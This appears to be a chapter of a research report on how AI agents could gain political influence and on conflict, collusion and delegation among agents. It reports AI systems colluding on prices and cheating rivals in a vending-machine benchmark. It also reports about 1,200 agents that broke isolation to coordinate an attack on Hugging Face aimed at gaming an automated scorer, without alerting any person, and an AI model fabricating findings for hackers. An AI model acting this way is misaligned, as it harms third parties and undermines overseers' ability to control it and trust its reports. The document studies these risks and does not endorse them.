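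These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wanted to use the larger initial effect would have to reach people shortly before they voted.

Persuading people to act may require different methods from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions in two experiments with 14,779 participants. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The strategies that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the signatures came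 mainly from people who already agreed. An agent could therefore gain influence by getting sympathisers to act, without changing anyone's opinion.

In all these experiments, people chose the positions and instructed the models to argue for them. The results suggest that a principal could use models to persuade people, but they provide no evidence that models would try to do so for purposes of their own.

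### Why persuasion may reach so few people

The participants in these studies were paid to sit through a political argument, which few people do by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 US voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

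The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one question as if it were a ballot measure. Stealth persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users in the stealth group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic subjects. But this explains only some of the gap. Even among users who heard the chatbot's case because of its instructions, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a long argument full of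 facts.

Arguing harder would make an attempt to persuade easier to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and people noticed at once. Even the restrained chatbot in the experiment seemed slightly more biased to its users than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to keep using it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on all 60 UK policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

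Each conversation in these studies had only one persuader, but a voter in a contested election would hear from several. If two equally persuasive agents argue opposite sides to the same people, their effects may largely cancel, though both principals will still have paid for the compute.

The case for hard limits is therefore strong when a company quietly changes a popular chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker when a few thousand votes will decide an election, and they tested only one issue and a deliberately cautious instruction. The commercial penalty also applies only to those with customers to lose. An agent that runs disposable social media accounts can argue as openly as it likes and replace any accounts that a platform closes.

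### Coordinated AI personas

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of agents that work together to influence political opinion. A swarm can imitate the way opinions spread among people, which a single chatbot cannot do. If 30 accounts with different histories and writing styles gradually adopt the same view, a reader may conclude that the view is common, and that could influence her even if she found none of their arguments convincing.

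*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about the risks in Africa, distinguishes swarms from the more familiar automated botnets and coordinated synthetic personas. An automated botnet is a network of accounts run by software. Coordinated synthetic personas have distinct identities but still take most of their direction from human operators. To count as a swarm, agents must keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue their objective with some autonomy. The paper concludes that the components already exist but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

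Researchers have already tried simpler AI personas on people who had not agreed to take part. Between late 2024 and early 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the team decided not to publish its results. No forum user appears to have exposed the accounts during the experiment, which suggests that personas can go undetected for months.

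The Zurich researchers set the aim, and a group of agents can meet the definition of a swarm with an aim set by people. The AI Security Institute's tests came closer to influence that nobody had asked for, because agents created fake profiles and tried to trick people into accepting malware. But they did this while carrying out an assigned task, and they targeted software developers rather than voters.

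A swarm of agents can bring up politics without waiting for a user to mention it, but it would still have to compete for attention with everything else on the platform, including other swarms. If every swarm doubled its output, none would gain on the others, and genuine users would make up a smaller part of the conversation.

### Paying and lobbying decision-makers

An agent with money could try to influence a few hundred legislators instead of millions of voters. Marino and Juels suggest that it might bribe them in cryptocurrency using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it automatically when a condition is met. A politician normally has little reason to trust an anonymous stranger's promise to pay, but a smart contract removes the need for trust because neither side can back out once the politician has done what it specifies. The agent could use the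 same method to pay a troll farm, a business that posts political messages for hire.

Marino and Juels describe these as possibilities and report no case in which an agent has done either. The method suits favours that a program can check, such as a public vote, better than those it would struggle to judge, such as a minister quietly softening a regulation. The payment would stay on a public ledger permanently, so investigators could trace it to the politician years later if he or she exchanged the coins somewhere that checks identities.

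Legal spending on politics is surprisingly small. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out that campaign contributions came to a tiny fraction of the government spending they were supposed to buy. Tullock's model predicts far more spending on politics. One explanation is that contributions buy little influence, in which case a rich agent could not simply buy a law. Another is that influence is cheap for those who know how to use it, and then even an agent with modest savings could affect policy.

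Lobbyists also do work for legislators. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and political advice that an overworked office could not produce. AI agents make this kind of help very cheap. A legislator's staff could use their own agents for the same work, which would make them less dependent on lobbyists if they trusted the agents.

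People have already used software much simpler than today's agents to lobby a regulator. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them in support of repeal. One college student had submitted 7.7 million against it, almost as many as the campaign, because each comment cost close to nothing for both.

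Agents can now make each message different, so officials can no longer spot a campaign by its repeated text. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested an early version of this in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). They sent emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The legislators replied to GPT-3's emails almost as often as to the students'. If officials respond by ignoring all such mail, citizens who write their own letters will lose influence too.

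People were behind both of these cases. Self-sovereign agents that lobbied for themselves would face the free-rider problem that Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Repealing a tax on agents' wealth would benefit every agent, including those that had contributed nothing, so each would prefer that others pay for the lobbying. A thousand agents with little money to spare might therefore lobby less effectively than one company. Copies that share a wallet would not have this problem, because they could lobby as one.

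### Becoming the adviser

Officials who ask an agent for advice give it opportunities that the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment lacked. Governments have begun to seek such advice formally. The United Arab Emirates decided to make a National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) reports that in September the cabinet approved another system of 32 specialised assistants, which analyse policies and regulations, assess their impact and make recommendations. The government also wants agents working in half of its sectors and operations within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the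 heart of government*.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as minister for artificial intelligence. He said it would take charge of public procurement, the contracts through which a government buys goods and services, and promised that it would be immune to bribes and threats. But the Tirana Times (2025) reported that the decree appointing Rama prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella.

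Diella has had little visible power since then. DW reports that it remains a chatbot and quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it makes decisions on its own. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee contracts. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging contracts for a criminal group, although the contract for Diella itself is not among those they suspect. Anyone who controls a chatbot's instructions or the documents it receives can decide what it will approve, even though the chatbot itself cannot be bribed.

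In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority often belongs to whoever is better informed. Diella has a formal title but apparently no real authority. The Emirati system has no vote, but it could acquire real authority if ministers lack the time to check its work. If a cabinet received 40 recommendations a month, examined ten and approved the rest unread, the adviser would effectively decide 30 of them.

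None of the persuasion experiments tested ministers, so it is uncertain how far an AI adviser could sway them. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so experience may protect officials a little. Officials also have more reason than survey participants to check a claim before acting on it. But they will hear from the adviser every week, so its influence has less time to fade.

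No public evidence suggests that either government's system has pursued its own aims. For now, the more likely concern is that such a system serves more than one principal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of an argument rely on the most capable models, power may shift to the companies that supply them, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. A cabinet that relies on one supplier's model faces the same risk, and it may not notice which options the model leaves out.

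Suppliers have good reason to compete to advise a ministry, because only one or a few can hold the post. An adviser that has worked through the ministry's files for several years will understand its work better than a newcomer, so a rival would have to spend more to offer advice of the same quality. In Tullock's model, contestants with higher costs spend less or stay out, so the incumbent could keep the post while spending little, even if its advice got worse.

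## When competing agents fight, bargain or collude

Two rivals who each spend $2.5 million on a contest for a $10 million tax break would both be better off splitting it and spending nothing. Most fights likewise use up money, equipment or computing time, so the two sides end up with less to share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight anyway. His answers also apply to AI agents, especially those that can't take a dispute to court.

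### Why a deal should beat a fight

Two agents, A and B, both want the same 100 chips. If they attack each other's servers, A ends up with all the chips with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 chips whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 chips from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 50 chips and B any deal that gives it more than 30, so both would do better with a split that gives A between 50 and 70 chips than by fighting.

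Fearon sets the value of the whole prize at 1 and calls these splits the bargaining range. It runs from

p − c_A to p + c_B

where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of fighting. Here it runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

The width of the range equals the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. For software, those losses may be small, because an agent that loses a skirmish may only have to restore itself from a backup. Smaller losses make fights less damaging, but they also leave less room for a deal. If each side lost one chip by fighting instead of ten, the range would shrink to between 59 and 61 chips, and a small mistake about the odds would be enough to put an offer outside it.

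### Hidden strengths and prizes that can't be split

Agents may fight because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A may have found an unpatched flaw in B's server, and B thinks the chance of this is 50 per cent. A would win a fight with probability 0.9 if it has found the flaw and 0.6 if it hasn't. B can guarantee peace by offering A 80 of the 100 chips, which leaves B with 20. If B offers 50 instead, A accepts if it hasn't found the flaw and fights if it has. B then keeps 50 chips half the time and gets nothing, after costs, the other half, for an average of 25. B therefore does better on average with the low offer, even though it brings a 50 per cent risk of a fight.

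A could avoid the fight by revealing the flaw, but then B would patch it. B also can't take A's word for it, because A would gain by claiming to have found a flaw even if it hadn't. Fearon describes a similar situation before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better information about both armies, but explaining to the Russians how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

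Some prizes are hard to divide. Only one program at a time can hold a lock on a file, and a ministry may want only one AI adviser. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because the sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. In the example, a lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of all 100 chips would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and both would prefer it to fighting. But if A lost the draw, it would have no chips and could still expect 50 from a fight, so it would have a reason to ignore the result.

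### The fast-growing rival

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. The problem gets worse when one side is growing quickly.

Suppose A and B divide the use of 100 chips every month, and both value each month 10 per cent less than the one before. If they fight, the winner keeps all the chips permanently, but each side loses the value of one month's use of the whole pool. Spread over the future at this discount rate, that loss equals 10 chips a month. A's probability of winning is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 from next month.

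If B fights now, it can expect an average of 30 chips a month. If it waits, it will be too weak to gain anything by fighting, and A can demand everything. A might offer B all 100 chips for the first month, but that month makes up only a tenth of the total value, so the offer is worth an average of 10 chips a month. B therefore attacks at once. Both would have preferred a permanent deal that gave A 65 chips a month and B 35. A would promise this today, but B can't rely on the promise because A will have no reason to keep it next month.

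Fearon's general condition for B to attack is

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c_B × (1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next month relative to this one, and c_B is B's cost of fighting, measured in months' use of the whole prize. With δ at 0.9 and c_B at 1, an increase in A's chances from 0.6 to 0.68 is already enough.

The speed of the change is crucial. If A's chances rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in monthly steps of 0.01, A could avert war each month by conceding enough chips, starting with 39 in the first. Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of war, and in each the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. States usually need years to build up an army, whereas the self-funding agents in the earlier example doubled in number every nine days for as long as they could find customers.

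In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It may do so without misunderstanding its rival or suspecting it of wanting to destroy anyone. Training agents to be honest about their intentions would therefore not be enough to prevent such attacks, unless the agents also kept their promises when doing so no longer benefited them.

Two companies can rely on a court to enforce a contract between them, and agents that work for them can rely on the same contract. A self-sovereign agent with no legal standing is more like a state, which has no higher authority to appeal to. It might instead use a smart contract. For example, A could deposit money that goes to B if A ever takes more than 65 chips. But breaking the deal would gain A 35 chips a month indefinitely, which is worth three and a half months' use of the entire pool, so the deposit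 would have to be worth at least that much. The contract would also need a reliable way to tell who was using the chips.

An advantage to striking first causes a related problem. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.5 by defending, it needs at least 65 chips to hold back. B could also attack first, so it won't accept a deal that gives A more than 60, and no deal satisfies both. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare among states, since European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. They may be more common among programs on a shared machine, where whichever acts first can shut the other down.

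### Programs that read each other

AI agents may be able to make promises that states can't, because other software can inspect them. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers two computer users who each decide whether to let the other use some of their disk space. The table adds the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use for this kind of game. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

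| | B shares | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more by refusing, and the same is true for B. So both refuse and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had refused.

Now each user submits a program that makes the decision, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz proposes a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. If both users submit this program, both get 3. If A switches to a program that always refuses, the texts differ, so B's program refuses too and A gets 1. If A switches to one that always shares, A gets 0. Neither user can gain by changing programs, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The promise to share is credible because the program carries it out automatically.

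Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. If A's program shares half the time and B's always shares, A averages 4 and B 1.5. With suitable penalties for deviating, that is an equilibrium too. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. Readable programs let agents keep a bargain, but the agents can still fight over which bargain to make.

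Requiring programs to match exactly is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one agent is written in C++ and the other in Python, they refuse to cooperate with each other even if they would behave identically. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops one remedy, a program that cooperates when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

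*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes another remedy, which uses simulation. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes it, the program shares outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does in the simulation. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level happens to share outright, which takes 20 levels on average. Every level above then shares too. A program that always refuses to share gets an average payoff of only 1.2 against this one, less than it would get by sharing.

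Real programs have been less successful. In a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models are better at analysing code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had removed comments and informative names. In another experiment, agents wrote their own programs and revised them after seeing their opponent's. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

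These programs were a few lines or pages long. An AI agent's decisions come from billions of weights, and reading the weights doesn't reveal what the agent will do. An agent could get around this by handing one decision, such as when to release a payment, to a short program that its rival can check. The rival would also need proof that this program was the one running. Trusted execution environments, the sealed processor areas that Spore.fun's agents use, can provide this proof if the rival trusts the chip's manufacturer. But the agent could still break the spirit of the deal in some way the program didn't cover.

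### Copies and mergers

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents will often meet others based on the same model. An agent might then reason that its counterpart will probably make the same choice it does. If the two choices in the disk-space game match with probability q, the agent can expect 3q from sharing and q + 5(1 − q) from refusing. Sharing looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

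Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Supporters of evidential decision theory accept it, because choosing to share is good evidence that the copy will share too. Supporters of causal decision theory reply that the choice doesn't affect the copy, so refusing still earns 2 more points if the copy shares and 1 more if it doesn't. Testing can show which view real models follow. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* mentions a 2026 benchmark in which models that were better at reasoning were more likely to refuse to cooperate when they played only once.

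Copies of a model can have different goals. Two agents that run on the same model have similar habits, but they are rivals if they are trying to get the same apartment for different users. Copies that share both funds and a goal have no such conflict.

Rivals could also merge. A could join B in building a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, rather than promising to respect B's share. Once both had handed their resources to the successor, neither would be left to break the deal. The AI systems of two rival states do something like this in the fictional forecast *AI 2027* (2025). But an agent that can copy itself could keep one copy on a rented machine, wait until its rival had handed everything over, and then resume the fight. A merger therefore requires each side to prove that it has kept nothing back, which may be harder than proving what a short program does.

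### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents that want the same outcome fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals end up with one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the rest. The wars Fearon describes fit this definition, and so does a depleted fishery. In collusion, agents cooperate when others want them to compete.

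An experiment on driving illustrates miscoordination. One version of GPT-3.5 was trained to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though both had the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through. Versions without this training failed in 2 of 40. Better communication should solve most problems of this kind, although drivers don't always have time to communicate.

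As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which groups of agents share a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but if the group takes too much, the resource collapses. Even the best of the 15 models tested prevented collapse in only 54 per cent of runs. Once one agent began to take too much, others often did the same.

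Making agents more capable may not reduce conflict or collusion, because the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want. It could make collusion worse, since the skills that let agents keep a peace agreement also let them maintain a cartel. A government would want two states' cyber agents to cooperate, but not two petrol stations' pricing agents.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

The prisoner's dilemma also describes two petrol stations. If both charge high prices, each earns 3. A station that undercuts the other earns 5 until the other responds, and after that both earn 1. Keeping prices high pays if

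3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ, the value of the next round relative to this one, is at least 0.5. Software that notices a price cut within minutes makes each round very short, so δ is close to 1 and undercutting gains almost nothing. Neither station has to contact the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they learned to charge more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far too many for a real shop to run. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in a 2023 paper that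 high prices can also arise because such programs explore too few alternatives, rather than because they have learned to punish each other for cutting prices.

Evidence from real markets comes from Germany, where many petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, but the original research, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, found this increase only where both stations had adopted the software. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other. This evidence is good but indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used algorithms from changes in their pricing.

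Language models can collude on prices without first being trained in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. An owner could therefore cause collusion by accident with an instruction that seemed prudent.

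Some models have fixed prices openly. Andon Labs also runs a multi-agent version of Vending-Bench, in which several models manage competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded all three of its competitors to charge the same prices, including $2.50 for standard items. When they raised their prices, the model congratulated itself on its coordination. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, kept the cheap ones to itself, and sold chocolate bars at a heavy markup to a competitor that had run out of stock.

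The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and no real customers paid the higher prices, so the result is weak evidence about how often agents would form cartels in an ordinary business. It does show that a model can propose a cartel without anyone suggesting one. It also shows that collusion and conflict can occur together, since Claude cooperated with its rivals against the customers while cheating those rivals on supplies.

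Price-fixing is easier to sustain than peace between agents that can destroy each other. A shop whose rival breaks a price agreement loses some sales and can retaliate the next day, but an agent can't retaliate once its rival has deleted it. Fearon notes that repeated dealings don't produce cooperation when one betrayal can be final. Competing agents may therefore collude to overcharge people while still fighting over the machines they run on.

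### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The largest known case of agents cooperating without permission ended in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

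OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. They were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and while looking for ways to cheat, some discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

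The agents quickly divided up the work. The one that started the message board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. This successor set up several research projects and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and participants often specialised in one part of it.

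They also created rules. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off on changing them, and gave one another a chance to veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. However, at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

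The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Others overwrote shared files that someone had asked them to leave alone. Hammond and colleagues would call much of this miscoordination, because the agents had broadly the same goal.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find volunteers who had little budget left or who believed they could no longer pass. One agent agreed to a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, because the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. An agent with a large remaining budget also hesitated before concluding: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

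That remark suggests that some of the sacrifices were small. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its own task too high for the likely benefit. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw no apparent free-riding. Olson's theory of collective action would predict some, since every agent could read the others' discoveries even if it contributed nothing. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their peers. Their training may have encouraged this, since an OpenAI researcher noted that it sometimes included collaboration with other agents.

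The main motive for the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group, and an agent could have more than one motive. Many hoped to find a way to make the scorer pass impossible tasks, but OpenAI had not implemented the check they were trying to fool.

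Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to join. None tried to alert a person, although between three and six considered it, according to a scan of the transcripts. These agents were not rivals, but their behaviour is still a serious concern for anyone who hopes to use rival AI systems as checks on one another.

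The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They caught it making errors, and they could not rule out that it had misrepresented the behaviour of the agents, some of which were copies of itself. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the classification of motives, which the investigators did not have time to check closely.

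The agents colluded in the sense that they worked together against the wishes of OpenAI, their principal, and to the detriment of Hugging Face. But they were not competing with each other. They were all trying to pass a test, each had its own task, and one agent's pass took nothing from another. A discovery about the scorer was just as useful however many agents knew it, so an agent lost almost nothing by sharing it. None of them had to divide money or chips with the others, or worry that an ally would grow strong enough to break a deal.

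Agents that do need the same chip have behaved differently. In ClashBench, agents often broke another program that was in their way to finish their own task, but in most cases they could not have negotiated with it. No experiment has yet given hundreds of agents separate wallets, a way to talk, and a shared supply of compute too small for all of them.

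## How delegation to agents can work against a state's aims

None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alert anyone at OpenAI, their principal. A government that gives work to AI agents runs a similar risk. It sees what its agents report and, eventually, some of the results, but little of what they do in between. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and political scientists have long applied the idea to states. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats a civilian government as a principal that has to work out whether its generals are doing what it asked.

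### What a government cannot see

Hidden action is what an agent does while its principal isn't watching. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved by delegating.

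Rare false reports take a lot of checking to find. Suppose an intelligence agency gets 200 reports a week from an agent, which has invented four of them, and analysts check a random 5 per cent. They have only about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to check more than half of the reports. With human officers, an agency can make up for rare checks with harsh penalties, since someone who could lose a career will be careful even when the risk of getting caught is small. It isn't clear that any threat works this way on an AI agent, although the agency can retrain or replace it.

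An agent has hidden information when its principal can't find out what it knows or how it is disposed to act. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, using criteria that British investigators later found too broad. The soldiers operating it could see the classification but not how weak its basis was.

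A language model is even harder to inspect, because nobody can read its weights to learn how it would act in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model would escalate catastrophically in military use. A supplier with an unusually cautious model would therefore struggle to prove its caution, and ministries might choose on speed and price instead.

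An agent with a badly specified objective does what it was told, but the instruction left out something the state wanted. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared welfare recipients' reported income with an average of their annual earnings and demanded money back when the two didn't match. The government wanted to save money, but it claimed A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and had to refund what it had collected and pay compensation. The software was far too simple to count as an agent, and officials had chosen the formula. An agent free to devise its own ways of recovering money could use formulas that no official had seen.

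Military objectives are just as easy to get wrong. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame about a confrontation between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. The briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Including this list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and GPT-4 less likely to hold fire. The list ranked the three aims but did not specify how much risk of war was acceptable to protect a ship. Closer monitoring would not have fixed this, because the models were arguably following their instructions.

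### Why rivals delegate anyway

A government that knew all this might keep people in charge of every important decision. Whether it could do so without putting itself at too great a disadvantage depends partly on its rivals. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to let agents run cyber operations without waiting for human approval. Each pair lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B delegates |
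|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one about sharing disk space. Each state gains 1 by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and get 2 each instead of the 3 each would get if neither delegated.

When only one state delegates to agents, it gains mainly because its rival still has to wait for human approval. If state A's agent can find and exploit a flaw in ten minutes, and state B's officers need an hour to approve a response, B will lose most of these exchanges. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how an arms race can start once a government bases its decisions on how its AI compares with an adversary's.

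The payoffs in the table hold only if agents do what their states want. Suppose instead that an agent fails badly with probability f, and that a failure lowers its state's payoff by L. The expected payoff from delegating is then f × L lower than in the table, whatever the rival does, so delegating is the better choice only if f × L is below 1. If L is 20, the state should delegate only if the chance of failure is under 5 per cent.

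Hidden information makes f hard to estimate. Two governments that put it at 2 per cent would both delegate and expect 1.6 each. If the true figure is 10 per cent, each will average 0 and gain no advantage over the other, whereas each would have got 3 if neither had delegated.

If the risk of failure is high enough, even a selfish government has a reason for restraint, whatever its rival does. But the reason is weaker if other countries suffer some of the damage. If half of the damage of 20 falls abroad, a government that ignores that half will tolerate a 10 per cent chance of failure instead of 5 per cent.

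### If delegation is visible or reversible

If the states play only once, making delegation visible changes nothing. Even if B can see that A has held back, B still gets more by delegating. Visibility matters when the states can respond to each other over time. Suppose they choose every month, value each month 10 per cent less than the one before, and delegate permanently once they notice that the other has done so. A state that delegates secretly gets 4 a month until its rival notices, and 2 a month after that. Holding back is at least as good if

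δ^k ≥ 1/2

where δ is 0.9 and k is the number of months the rival takes to notice. Restraint can therefore last if each side would notice within six months, but not if it would take seven. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an agent needs an officer's approval. A ministry could remove that requirement by changing a setting.

A state may also want its rival to know that it has delegated decisions to an agent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. A government could use this to deter an attack, but it would give up some of its ability to change its mind. If its agent then mistook an accident for an attack and carried out the threat, the result would be a disaster for both sides.

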